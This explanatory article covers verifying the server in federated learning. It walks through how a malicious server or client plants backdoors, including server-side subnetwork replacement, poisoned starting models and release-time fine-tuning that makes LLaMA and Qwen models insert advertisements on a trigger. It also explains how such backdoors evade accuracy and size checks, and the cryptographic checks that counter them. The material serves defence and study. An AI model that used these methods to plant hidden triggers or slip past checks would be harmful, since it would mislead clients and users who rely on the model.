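# Cryptographic verification of the server in federated learning, and whether it can detect planted backdoors

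## Federated training, backdoors and cryptographic proofs

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a new global model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold photographs and typed messages that people may not want to upload. Others have since proposed it for hospitals, insurers and drug companies.

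Keeping raw data on clients' devices protects it, but McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". Each client sees only its own update and the model the server returns, so it cannot redo the server's calculation. A dishonest server could therefore return a different model, perhaps one with hidden behaviour that only the server knows how to trigger. Cryptographic checks can replace part of the trust that clients place in the server.

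### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging, runs in rounds. Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples and the participating clients hold $n$ in total. Round $t$ then goes as follows.

1. The server sends the clients the current model $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters).
2. Each client takes a small batch $b$ of its examples, computes how the model's error $\ell$ on that batch changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. It goes through its data in this way one or more times and arrives at its own model $w_{t+1}^k$.
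3. The server collects these models and returns their weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

If client $k$'s update is the difference $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the same rule can be written as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} u_k$, because the weights $\frac{n_k}{n}$ add up to one. A formula that turns updates into the next global model is called an aggregation rule.

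Suppose a parameter starts at 2.00, and training by three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples moves it by +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2. Weighted by number of examples, the total change is 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.14, so the parameter becomes 2.14. If the server has told the client with 100 examples the true total of 1,000, that client can work out that it should have contributed 0.05. It cannot tell whether the other 0.09 came from two real clients or the server made it up.

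Averaging also relies on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 examples. The average of two networks performed badly if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. So it matters to each client that the others received the same $w_t$.

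### Hospitals and phones

How much a client can feasibly check depends on the kind of client. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-silo" training among organisations from "cross-device" training across phones and similar devices. Cross-silo training typically involves 2 to 100 clients, which have known identities, are almost always available and can take part in every round. Cross-device training has a pool of a million to ten billion devices. The server runs 500 to 10,000 rounds and selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for each, of which 5% or more are expected to drop out. A given phone will probably contribute to a model only once.

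A hospital can therefore keep every message it has received, compare one round with the next, and leave a machine running for some minutes to verify a proof. It also knows which other hospitals belong to the group. A phone takes part in a single round, while it is charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and cannot independently check whether the thousands of other participants exist. Many protocols assume clients that are more like hospitals. In *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), for instance, every client has the public keys of all the others from the start, which is easy to arrange for twenty hospitals but hard for a changing population of phones.

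### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when an input carries a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a model that reads chest scans might perform normally unless a scan has a small bright square in one corner, in which case it reports "healthy" whatever the scan shows. The square is the trigger, and "healthy" is the attacker's target.

Two measures describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Write $f$ for the model, $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $y^*$ for the target. Then

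$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{x : f(T(x)) = y^*\}}{\#\{x\}}$$

where $x$ runs over test inputs whose correct answer is not $y^*$. (With the healthy patients left in, the rate would look high for any competent model.) A successful backdoor combines a high attack success rate with a clean accuracy close to that of an honest model. The scan reader might classify 94 of 100 ordinary scans correctly, just as it did before the attack, and still call 97 of 100 marked scans healthy. A hospital that tests the model on its own patients measures the 94. To measure the 97 it would need the trigger, or a good guess at it.

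Most research on backdoors in federated learning has looked at dishonest clients. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, describe two ways a client can plant a backdoor. It can tamper with its training data, for example by adding the trigger to some examples and changing their labels, or it can skip the training and construct a harmful update. The server can plant a backdoor more directly, because it writes the global model itself.

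### Secure aggregation

Model updates can reveal the data used to compute them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, observe that someone who inspects a phone's latest update can sometimes recover individual words its owner typed. They propose secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. Each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed number. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum. If a phone drops out halfway, the masks it shares with other clients don't cancel. Each client therefore splits the key behind its masks into shares beforehand and gives them to the other clients, so that enough of them together can restore the key.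 A second, private mask protects a client whose update arrives late, after the server has recovered its key.

Under secure aggregation, the server can still ignore the sum it has computed and send back something else. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, note that a malicious server can silently omit or alter updates. They propose that a client plant a short-lived backdoor in its update and check for it in the returned model. Further training then erases the backdoor. Secure aggregation also makes dishonest clients harder to catch. According to *SAFELearning* (2021), one malicious client can replace the global model through its update, and the server has trouble noticing because the individual updates are hidden.

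### Commitments and signatures

If nobody may see the updates, a check on the server has to use something in their place, such as commitments. A commitment is a short value that fixes a hidden number so that its owner cannot change the number later. The owner publishes the commitment and can later open it by revealing the number.

Much of the work on verifying servers uses the scheme of Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*. It needs a group of prime order $q$ and two elements of it, $g$ and $h$, such that nobody knows the exponent that turns $g$ into $h$ (the discrete logarithm $\log_g h$). To commit to a number $m$, the client picks a random $r$ and publishes

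$$E(m, r) = g^m h^r$$

The scheme is hiding because $r$ is uniformly random, which makes $E(m,r)$ uniformly random for every $m$. Even an observer with unlimited computing power therefore learns nothing about $m$ from the commitment. The scheme is also binding, provided that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. A client who could open one commitment as both $m$ and a different $m'$, so that $g^m h^r = g^{m'} h^{r'}$, could compute $\log_g h = (m - m')/(r' - r) \bmod q$, which nobody is supposed to know.

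Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, so $E(m,r) \cdot E(m',r') = E(m+m', r+r')$. For example, working modulo 23 with $g = 2$, $h = 3$ and $q = 11$, $E(4,2) = 6$ and $E(3,6) = 13$. Their product is 78, which is 9 modulo 23, and $E(7,8)$ is also 9. The group must be large, because in a small one like this anyone can find $\log_g h$ by trial. Here $2^8$ is 3 modulo 23, so $\log_g h = 8$. Someone who knows this can open the commitment 6 as the number 5 instead of 4, because $E(5,6)$ is also 6. Real systems use groups in which this search is infeasible.

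The property is useful because federated averaging consists mostly of addition. Homomorphic hashes use the same idea, in that combining the hashes of several vectors gives the hash of their sum. Model parameters are fractions, but the group works with whole numbers modulo $q$, so clients first scale and round their updates to bounded integers. Masking protocols also need this step, as in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026).

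A commitment does not reveal who made it, so clients use digital signatures. Each client holds a secret key, which it uses to sign messages, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature on a new message, except with negligible probability. If each client signs its commitment, the server cannot replace it with another under that client's name. Bonawitz and colleagues have clients register their public keys on a bulletin board, a public record, so that the server cannot simulate clients at will. This protection depends on the registration, because a signature shows only that the holder of some key signed, and a server that manages to register its own keys can sign with them.

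### Zero-knowledge proofs and SNARKs

Commitments alone are enough for simple sums. For more complicated rules, the server can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it computed correctly on hidden numbers. In such a proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a public statement is true without revealing anything else. The witness is the prover's secret information that makes the statement true.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) introduced zero-knowledge proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. In one of their examples, the prover wants to show that a number $y$ is not a square modulo $x$, which is hard to determine for large $x$. The verifier secretly flips a coin. On heads it sends the prover a random square, and on tails it sends a random square multiplied by $y$. The prover has to say how the coin landed. If $y$ is not a square, the number sent is a square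 only on heads, so a prover that can recognise squares always answers correctly. If $y$ is a square, the prover cannot tell the two cases apart and can only guess, with less than one chance in a trillion of being right on 40 flips in a row. An honest verifier learns nothing else from the answers, because it already knows how each coin landed. A dishonest verifier could send some other number to find out whether it is a square, so the paper also gives a more elaborate version that prevents this.

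The example contains the three defining properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a cheating prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Soundness protects clients from a cheating server. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of language model training, describes soundness as preventing a cheating trainer from replacing the committed weights or changing the declared architecture.

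Forty exchanges with each of several thousand clients would be impractical. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that the prover computes once and anyone can check without further exchanges. The prover first expresses the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that outputs zero exactly when all the required conditions hold. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes three algorithms: one generates a proving key and a verification key for the circuit, one produces the proof from the statement and the witness, and one accepts or rejects the proof. In Wang and colleagues' proof for a sum of updates, the statement consists of the clients' signed commitments and a commitment to the total. The witness consists of the updates, the random numbers in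 the commitments, and the total. The circuit checks that each commitment opens to its update, that the updates add up to the total, and that the signatures are genuine.

The server has to prove that it knows openings that fit, because proving only that they exist would be worthless. A Pedersen commitment hides its content perfectly, so for every number there is some $r$ that would open it to that number, and suitable openings therefore always exist. As long as the server cannot compute the discrete logarithm, the only openings it can know are those the clients gave it.

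Verifying a proof takes much less computation than generating one. Avent and colleagues describe proofs of a few hundred bytes that take milliseconds to verify, but they add that the verification work grows with the length of the public statement, and a statement about a server's aggregation has to cover many clients' inputs. Generating a proof takes a lot of computation, more than the original task. Many of the most compact systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates the public keys from secret numbers and then destroys those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

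### Procedure and model

The question of whether cryptography can detect a server that plants a backdoor has two parts: whether the server followed the agreed procedure, and whether the resulting model is free of backdoors.

A proof system can check whether the server followed the procedure, because the answer depends on how recorded values relate to each other. The previous model, the committed updates, the aggregation rule and any random numbers the rule requires together determine the next model, so the released model can be checked against it. A model that passes has procedural correctness. Lesaignoux and colleagues define the matching security goal, aggregation soundness, as the requirement that no efficient server can produce an accepted proof for an output that is inconsistent with the public procedure applied to the complete set of authenticated inputs for the round. The set must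 be complete because a server that can quietly omit inputs can steer an average even if it adds the rest correctly. A client also has to know that the commitments listed in the statement are the right ones, and it can vouch only for its own. Avent and colleagues noted early on that when the verifier is a client, the statement involves other clients' inputs and is hard to make trustworthy.

Whether a model has a backdoor depends on how it behaves on inputs that may not have been tested yet. Calculating the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger and the target, which an attacker does not publish. A server could prove that a particular trigger fails on a particular set of test images, but to prove that no trigger works, it would have to cover every pattern an attacker might have chosen, and the parties have no agreed formula for that claim to put into a circuit.

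A server can break the agreed procedure and still produce a harmless model, for example by dropping a slow client's update without permission. It can also follow the procedure, and prove that it did, while averaging in a client's update that carries a backdoor. Whether such a proof also rules out a backdoor depends on what one assumes about the clients. In their survey *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, Zhang and Yu (2022) found that research on verifying the server commonly assumes clients who are curious about one another's data but upload their updates truthfully. Under that assumption, and if the training data is also clean, the server can plant a backdoor only by departing from the procedure, which a sound proof covering every step would expose. Lesaignoux and colleagues instead allow up to half of the clients to be malicious, and they treat poisoned updates as a threat separate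 from the server's deviation, with its own defence.

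## How a server can plant a backdoor

In federated averaging, the server does everything except the local training, so it has many opportunities to cheat. Before training, it can supply a starting model that already contains a backdoor. At the start of a round, it can select clients that it controls, add fake participants (Sybil clients) or send different clients different models. Once updates arrive, it can omit some, replace them, change their weights or invent new ones, and it can alter the average after computing it. If the procedure uses random numbers, the server can choose values that suit its purpose. After the last round, it can change the model before releasing it.

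Defences against dishonest clients usually rely on an honest server. *FedSurrogate*, a backdoor defence published in 2026, assumes the server is uncompromised. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned client updates as an attacker's only way to tamper with the model. It lists 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, 11 of which offer no security guarantee against poisoning. The other three offer rules such as Krum, which limit the influence of unusual updates. The server runs these rules itself, so they do not constrain a dishonest server.

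### Tampering with the inputs

Suppose again that a parameter starts at 2.00 and that clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples propose changes of +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2. The honest result is 2.14. If the server returned 3.00 instead, a check on the addition would catch it. But the server can also invent a fourth client with 1,000 examples and an update of +1.86. The average change is then (0.14 + 1.86)/2 = 1.00, so the new value is 3.00 and the arithmetic is correct. If nothing limits the size of an update, the server can produce any model by inventing one client. A check on the addition therefore gives little protection unless it also fixes the list of inputs.

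Omitting updates gives the server less freedom. Without the client that proposed −0.1, the parameter becomes 2.24. The server can also drop or reweight the other three clients' updates, but unless it uses negative weights, the result stays between 1.90 and 2.50, the lowest and highest values they proposed. If all the clients are honest, a mixture of their updates is unlikely to contain a backdoor with a trigger of the server's choosing. The danger is greater if the server has an accomplice among the clients, because it can give the accomplice's update most of the weight. When the aggregation rule filters out suspicious updates, the server can get the same result by falsifying the filter. Lesaignoux and colleagues require their proof to rule out altered similarity scores, thresholds and selection decisions, among other deviations.

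A server that controls which clients take part can also make more use of an accomplice. Chen and colleagues argue that many published attacks assume an unrealistic number of malicious participants. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control at least 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of them into a round. The chance that a particular client takes part in five given rounds is one in 100,000. These odds limit an outside attacker, but a server that selects the clients itself can include its accomplices every time.

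### Rewriting the model between rounds

In the simplest attack, the server changes the average of the clients' updates without altering the updates themselves. Researchers first used this technique for a benign purpose in *WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020), where a trusted server planted a backdoor as a watermark so that the model's owner could recognise stolen copies. After each aggregation, the server retrained the global model on 100 images of random noise overlaid with patterns, each with an assigned label. It needed none of the clients' data, and the clients did nothing differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the final models gave the assigned label for about 99% of the watermark images. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was at most 0.7 percentage points lower than without the watermark.

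Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) describe *DABS* as the first work to consider a malicious server that backdoors federated learning. They simulated 100 clients, each with 500 CIFAR-10 images, who trained an image-recognition network called VGG-16. Ten clients took part in each round. In one version, they spread the images evenly, and in the other, each client had images from at most two classes.

The attack began once the model had largely converged, after about 50 rounds with evenly distributed data and 100 with unevenly distributed data. Every ten rounds, the server replaced a very narrow part of the network with a small subnetwork. It had trained this subnetwork on unrelated public images to respond strongly to a white patch, the trigger, and hardly at all to anything else. Sun and colleagues compared this attack with two attacks that each used one malicious client per round, and with a server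 that made the replacement only once, at the end of training.

| Attack | Success, even data | Accuracy drop, even data | Success, uneven data | Accuracy drop, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client poisons its training data | 100% | 1.75% | 0.02% | 5.98% |
| A client replaces the subnetwork | 99.92% | 0.93% | 84.08% | 3.28% |
| The server replaces it once, at the end | 96.84% | 3.29% | 100% | 0.28% |
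| The server replaces it every ten rounds (DABS) | 100% | 0.42% | 100% | 0.17% |

The client attacks' success rate swung widely from round to round as the server averaged the malicious update with honest ones, so their figures depend partly on when training stopped. With a small logo as the trigger instead of the white patch, the client attacks ended at 9–13% success, while both server attacks exceeded 99%.

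Sun and colleagues call the accuracy loss from the single replacement unacceptable, which is fair for even data, where the loss reached 7.85% with the logo. With uneven data, it was only 0.28% or 0.54%. Repeating the replacement probably helps because the clients' honest training repairs some of the damage between replacements. A single replacement may still be enough for a server that cannot repeat it.

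Sun and colleagues also describe DABS as difficult to detect, but they tested one network on one dataset and did not try any detection method. A cryptographic check would detect it easily, because the server returns something other than the average in every attack round.

The attack works because the server can write to every parameter. In split learning, a related method, the clients keep part of the network and the server holds the rest. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two attacks and found split learning highly resistant to a server without access to the clients' part. Other attacks may still succeed, since *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes a framework that trains auxiliary models alongside the server's part to make a backdoor persist.

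### A backdoor in the starting model

Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, studied a backdoor that is planted before any client has trained. The server uses large general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Dall-E, to generate synthetic text and images. It trains the starting model on this data, then uses the data again in every round to combine what the clients have learned. An outsider tampers with the server's instructions to the generator so that some of the synthetic examples carry a trigger and the wrong label. The attack works even if the server is honest, but a malicious server could do the same.

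All the clients were honest and had clean data, yet the attack succeeded on about 90% of images with the trigger and 71–79% of texts. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 3%. But the backdoor depended on repeated use of the poisoned data. When Li and colleagues poisoned only the data for the starting model, the success rate on CIFAR-10 gradually fell to about 10%. Tekgul and colleagues found the same with their watermark. When they put it only in the starting model, the final CIFAR-10 models recognised about 15% of the watermark images, hardly more than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

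Honest training can therefore gradually erase a backdoor in the starting model. These experiments ran for 50 to 250 rounds, though, and briefly fine-tuning a large existing model might erase less of the backdoor. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) considers a different attack, in which the server manipulates the initial state of an adapter (a small component that clients train in place of the full language model) to reconstruct a client's training data despite secure aggregation. The server can carry out this attack while adding up the updates correctly, so a proof of the addition would not reveal it.

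### Changing the model at release

Changing the model after the last round helps the attacker because no more honest training follows. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a server that fine-tunes the finished model just before releasing it. Their models answer medical, mental-health and legal questions. The backdoor makes a model slip an advertisement into an otherwise plausible answer, for example by recommending a particular clinic when a patient asks for one.

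Planting a backdoor is harder for the server because it lacks the clients' data. Zhu and colleagues measured how much this matters using four clients and LLaMA-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Another language model graded answers to ordinary questions out of ten, and the honestly trained model scored 7.69. Fine-tuning on invented medical questions gave 93% attack success but cut the score to 4.67. With a public medical dataset, attack success was 32% and the score was 5.75. With the clients' own data, attack success was 95% and the score was 7.47.

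A real server would not have that data, so Zhu and colleagues had the server recover many of the words in the training data from the clients' updates and ask another language model to write similar questions and answers. This worked almost as well as using the real data, with 95% success and a score of 7.41. Across the four main datasets, success was 95–100% for LLaMA-3.1-8B when clients trained all its parameters, and 75–100% for Qwen3-8B. Secure aggregation didn't stop the attack in the configurations they tested, because the server could recover enough from the sum of the updates to succeed 98–100% of the time.

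This server breaks the agreed procedure, because federated averaging includes no secret fine-tuning at the end, although Zhu and colleagues call the server "malicious yet protocol-compliant". A cryptographic check could expose the change, but it would have to cover the released model, because a proof of the last averaging step stays valid for the model as it was before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues suggest protocols that verify the aggregation as a remedy, but warn that these remain resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters.

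### Why an accuracy test misses the change

A client that tests the returned model on its own data measures only clean accuracy, because ordinary test images would contain the trigger only by accident. Suppose the client has 500 test images and an honest model would classify 85% of such images correctly. The measured accuracy would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points by chance ($\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 500} \approx 0.016$). The losses of 0.42% and 0.17% in DABS are much smaller. A larger test set would reduce this error, but the client would still not know how the honest average would have scored, and accuracy varies between rounds.

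Users are more likely to set off a backdoor by accident when the trigger is something people naturally say. Zhu and colleagues' backdoors still worked 84–92% of the time when users reworded the trigger phrase, so a hospital that happened to ask for a clinic might see the advertisement. It would then have to recognise that this one recommendation was part of a pattern.

Clients can try other tests without cryptography. Zhu and colleagues compared the size of the final change to the model with the changes in earlier rounds, and found it 2.4 and 2.9 times as large on two datasets. This test would catch a careless server, but the researchers point out that an attacker could limit its change. They also had clients fine-tune the released model on their own data. The attack success rate fell from 95% to 42% after 40 small training steps, and to 8% after 100.

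The watermark of Tekgul and colleagues, which the server renewed in every round, was much harder to remove. In the CIFAR-10 models they report in detail, watermark accuracy was still at least 96% after a single client fine-tuned the model for 100 passes over its own data. They also tried Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches a model for small patterns that push every input towards one class. It found nothing suspicious in their digit-recognition models. It flagged the CIFAR-10 models, but the patterns it reconstructed looked nothing like the real ones.

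Cryptographic checks avoid the search for a trigger, but each kind of interference calls for a different check.

| What the server does | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|
| Alters the average after computing it | Homomorphic hashes or commitments for a simple sum, or a zero-knowledge proof for a more complicated rule |
| Omits, replaces or reweights updates | The same check, applied to a complete list of signed commitments and agreed weights |
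| Falsifies the filtering of suspicious updates | A zero-knowledge proof that covers the filtering as well as the averaging |
| Invents updates or adds Sybil clients | Signatures, with registration that ties each key to a real participant |
| Selects its accomplices to take part | A random selection that clients can recompute from public random numbers |
| Sends different clients different models | Comparison of the models' hashes between clients or on a bulletin board |
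| Supplies a tainted starting model | A commitment to the agreed starting model, with a proof of how someone produced it (the commitment alone exposes only a later swap) |
| Chooses convenient random numbers | Random numbers from a source that the server cannot influence, with a proof that it used them |
| Changes the model at release | Comparison of the released model's hash with that of the last model a proof covers |

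## Checking a sum of updates with hashes and commitments

### Repeating the sum

The simplest way to check the server's arithmetic is to repeat it. Each client signs its update, the server forwards all the signed updates to every client, and each client adds them up and compares its total with the server's.

Whether clients can download each other's updates depends mostly on how many clients there are. Suppose ten institutions train a model with 25 million parameters of four bytes each, so that each update is 100 MB. Every round, each institution has to download the other nine updates, or 900 MB, on top of the 100 MB for the new model. The extra 900 MB takes 72 seconds over a 100-megabit-per-second connection and adds up to 90 GB over 100 rounds, which a hospital can manage. With 1,000 phones, each phone would have to download almost 100 GB per round.

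If clients repeat the sum themselves, they also see each other's updates, which can reveal training data. They could exchange masked updates instead and remove the masks from the total, but they would still download just as much data. Most protocols therefore compute a short value from each update, and clients add up these values instead.

### Turning updates into integers

These hashes and commitments only work with exact arithmetic. Computers round fractions after every addition, so two clients that add the same updates in a different order can get slightly different totals. Clients therefore convert their updates to whole numbers modulo a prime $p$ before anyone adds them.

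*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses a simple conversion, multiplying each number by a scaling factor $\Delta$ and rounding to the nearest integer. With $\Delta = 1{,}000$, a change of 0.0314 becomes 31. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range. Modulo 101, for example, −3 becomes 98, and a client reads any result above 50 as negative. To recover the average, the client divides the total by $\Delta$ and by the number of participants.

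The prime $p$ must be large enough that the true sum never wraps around. If $n$ clients each submit numbers no larger than $B$ in absolute value, $nB$ must stay below $p/2$. With 1,000 clients, changes between −1 and 1, and $\Delta = 65{,}536$, the sum can reach about 65.5 million in either direction, so $p$ must exceed 131 million. For a weighted average, each client can multiply its update by its number of examples before rounding, and submit the number of examples as an extra entry in the vector. This increases $B$, so $p$ must be larger too.

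Rounding slightly reduces accuracy. In *EIFL*, Liao, Li and Wang (2026) rounded to 16 bits in experiments with 100 clients. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.1% to 97.4% on a set of handwritten digits, and training took 16 and 22 more rounds, respectively. They attribute the difference mainly to the rounding.

### A random projection

Suppose the clients share a secret vector $v = (v_1, \dots, v_d)$ of random numbers modulo $p$, with one entry for each of the model's $d$ parameters. The server does not know $v$. Client $i$ multiplies each entry of its update $u_i$ by the matching entry of $v$ and adds up the products:

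$$t_i = v \cdot u_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} v_j\, u_{i,j} \bmod p$$

This number, the projection of the update onto $v$, serves as a tag. It is a single number however long the update is. If $s$ is the true sum of the updates, changing the order of addition gives

$$\sum_i t_i = \sum_i \sum_j v_j\, u_{i,j} = \sum_j v_j \sum_i u_{i,j} = v \cdot s \pmod p$$

The projection of the sum therefore equals the sum of the projections. A client can project the vector the server returns and compare the result with the sum of the tags.

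With $p = 101$ and $v = (10, 7)$, three clients with the updates (3, 5), (4, 1) and (2, 7) have the tags 65, 47 and 69, which add up to 181, or 80 modulo 101. The true sum is (9, 13), and its projection is 90 + 91 = 181, which is also 80 modulo 101. If the server returns (9, 14) instead, the projection is 188, or 87 modulo 101, and the check fails.

A false sum can pass the check by luck. If the server changes the true sum $s$ to $s + e$, the result passes only if $v \cdot e = 0$ modulo $p$. At least one entry $e_j$ is not zero, so for any values of the other entries of $v$, exactly one of the $p$ possible values of $v_j$ makes the total zero. A server that knows nothing about $v$ therefore has a $1/p$ chance of passing. That is about 1% for $p = 101$, but less than one in $10^{38}$ for a 128-bit prime. Zhou points out that the tags can use a larger prime than the updates do, because the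 true sum never wraps around.

This calculation applies only if the server cannot change the total of the tags. If it can, it may double both the vector and the tag total. The vector (18, 26) has the projection 362, and twice the tag total of 80 is 160, and both equal 59 modulo 101. Protocols prevent this by having clients sign their tags or by hiding the total from the server. Clients should also use a new $v$ in each round, because every total the server sees gives it an equation involving the old $v$.

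### When a client helps the server

The check stops working if a single client tells the server what $v$ is, because the server can then make a change whose projection is zero. With $v = (10, 7)$, it can add 7 to the first entry and subtract 10 from the second, because 70 − 70 = 0. The false sum (16, 3) has the projection 160 + 21 = 181, which reduces to 80, the same as for the true sum. In a model with 25 million parameters, the check is still only one equation. To plant a backdoor, the server can set 24,999,999 parameters as it likes and calculate the last, or spread the correction over several parameters so that none of them looks odd.

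Hahn, Kim and colleagues designed *VerSA*, a protocol for phones, to avoid both the heavy cryptographic computation of earlier protocols and their reliance on a trusted setup among all users. VerSA is fast, but Liao and colleagues point out that every client has to hold the same secret vector and keep it from the server. The server can learn that vector by controlling just one phone among thousands.

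Zhou sets such collusion aside, arguing that a colluding client could get the same result by submitting the server's change as its own update. But a client has to sign the update it submits, and an aggregation rule that limits or filters unusual updates may reduce the effect of a poisoned one. A server that knows $v$ can wait to see the honest sum and then change it by any amount, without leaving any sign of who helped, so clients are better off with a check that needs no secret.

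### Homomorphic hashes

A homomorphic hash provides one. It uses a group of large prime order $q$, as Pedersen commitments do, with a separate public element $g_j$ for each parameter:

$$H(x) = g_1^{x_1} g_2^{x_2} \cdots g_d^{x_d}$$

This is a Pedersen commitment to a whole vector, without the random factor that hides its content. The result is one group element, typically about 32 bytes. Multiplying two hashes adds the exponents, so $H(x) \cdot H(y) = H(x + y)$. Each client signs the hash of its update. When the server returns a sum $s'$, every client checks the signatures, multiplies the hashes and accepts $s'$ only if

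$$H(s') = \prod_i H(u_i)$$

The elements $g_1 = 64$ and $g_2 = 122$ generate a group of order 101 modulo 607. With these elements, the three updates from before, (3, 5), (4, 1) and (2, 7), have the hashes 391, 570 and 451, whose product is 26 modulo 607. The true sum (9, 13) also has the hash 26, whereas the false sum (9, 14) has the hash 137.

To see why a dishonest server cannot get around this, suppose it returns some $s' \neq s$ that passes. The product of the signed hashes is $H(s)$, so $H(s') = H(s)$. The server has found a collision, that is, two different vectors with the same hash. Anyone who can find collisions can also compute discrete logarithms. To find $\log_g h$ for two given elements $g$ and $h$, choose random numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ and use the elements $g_j = g^{\alpha_j} h^{\beta_j}$ for the hash. If $e = s' - s$ is the difference between the colliding vectors,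 then

$$g^{\sum_j \alpha_j e_j}\, h^{\sum_j \beta_j e_j} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log_g h = -\frac{\sum_j \alpha_j e_j}{\sum_j \beta_j e_j} \bmod q$$

This fails only if the denominator is zero. Each $g_j$ looks uniformly random whatever $\beta_j$ is, so nobody who sees only the $g_j$ can deliberately make the denominator zero, and it is zero by chance with probability $1/q$. A server that could regularly get false sums accepted could therefore solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible in large groups.

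A false sum with the same hash is easy to find in the example's small group, where 122 equals $64^{78}$. Anyone who knows this can add 9 to the first entry and subtract 4 from the second without changing the hash, so the false sum (18, 9) also has the hash 26. A server that chose the elements $g_j$ itself could build in such relations, so clients have to derive the elements in a public way, for example from a fixed text.

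A colluding client has no secret to leak in this scheme. It can sign a hash that does not match its update, but that only amounts to submitting a different update. It could also choose its contribution after seeing the others', so protocols make every client commit first.

### VerifyNet and VeriFL

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) describe *VerifyNet* as the first framework that both hides the updates and lets clients verify the sum. The clients mask their updates, and the server returns the sum with a proof based on a homomorphic hash. The protocol still works if some clients drop out. According to Zhang and Yu, one drawback is that clients have to trust the third party that generates and distributes the keys not to collude with anyone. Another is that the hash relies on bilinear pairings, a slow operation on points of elliptic curves, for every entry of the update. Gao (2023) adds in *VCD-FL*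 that VerifyNet's traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

In *VeriFL* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the traffic for verification no longer depends on the size of the model, only on the number of clients. Each client commits to a short hash of its update and reveals the hash later, when the clients verify the sum. Each client still has to hash its own update and the returned sum, which takes longer for larger models.

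*Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022) describes and repairs a flaw in VeriFL. The hash of a given vector is always the same, so once a client reveals its hash, an attacker can hash guesses at the update and check for a match. If the update could only be one of a thousand vectors, the attacker needs at most a thousand guesses. Most updates are far less predictable than that, but the security proof was meant to rule out any leak. The flaw affects the clients' privacy but does not let the server pass off a false sum.

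In the repaired protocol, clients hash their masked updates, which look random:

1. Each client commits to the seeds from which it generates its masks.
2. It sends the server its masked update and a signed hash of it.
3. The server publishes the sum of the masked updates, along with all the hashes.
4. The clients sign a record of the hashes and commitments they have received, and go on only if enough of them have signed the same record.
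5. They reveal the seeds they need to remove the masks from the sum, check these against the commitments, and unmask the sum themselves.

The clients then check the masked sum against the product of the hashes. Each signature also covers the round number, so the server cannot present an old hash as a new one. *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* raises such replay attacks in connection with VerifyNet. Because the clients hash their masked updates, which the server also holds, the server can recompute each hash and catch a client that signs a wrong one to make an honest server look guilty.

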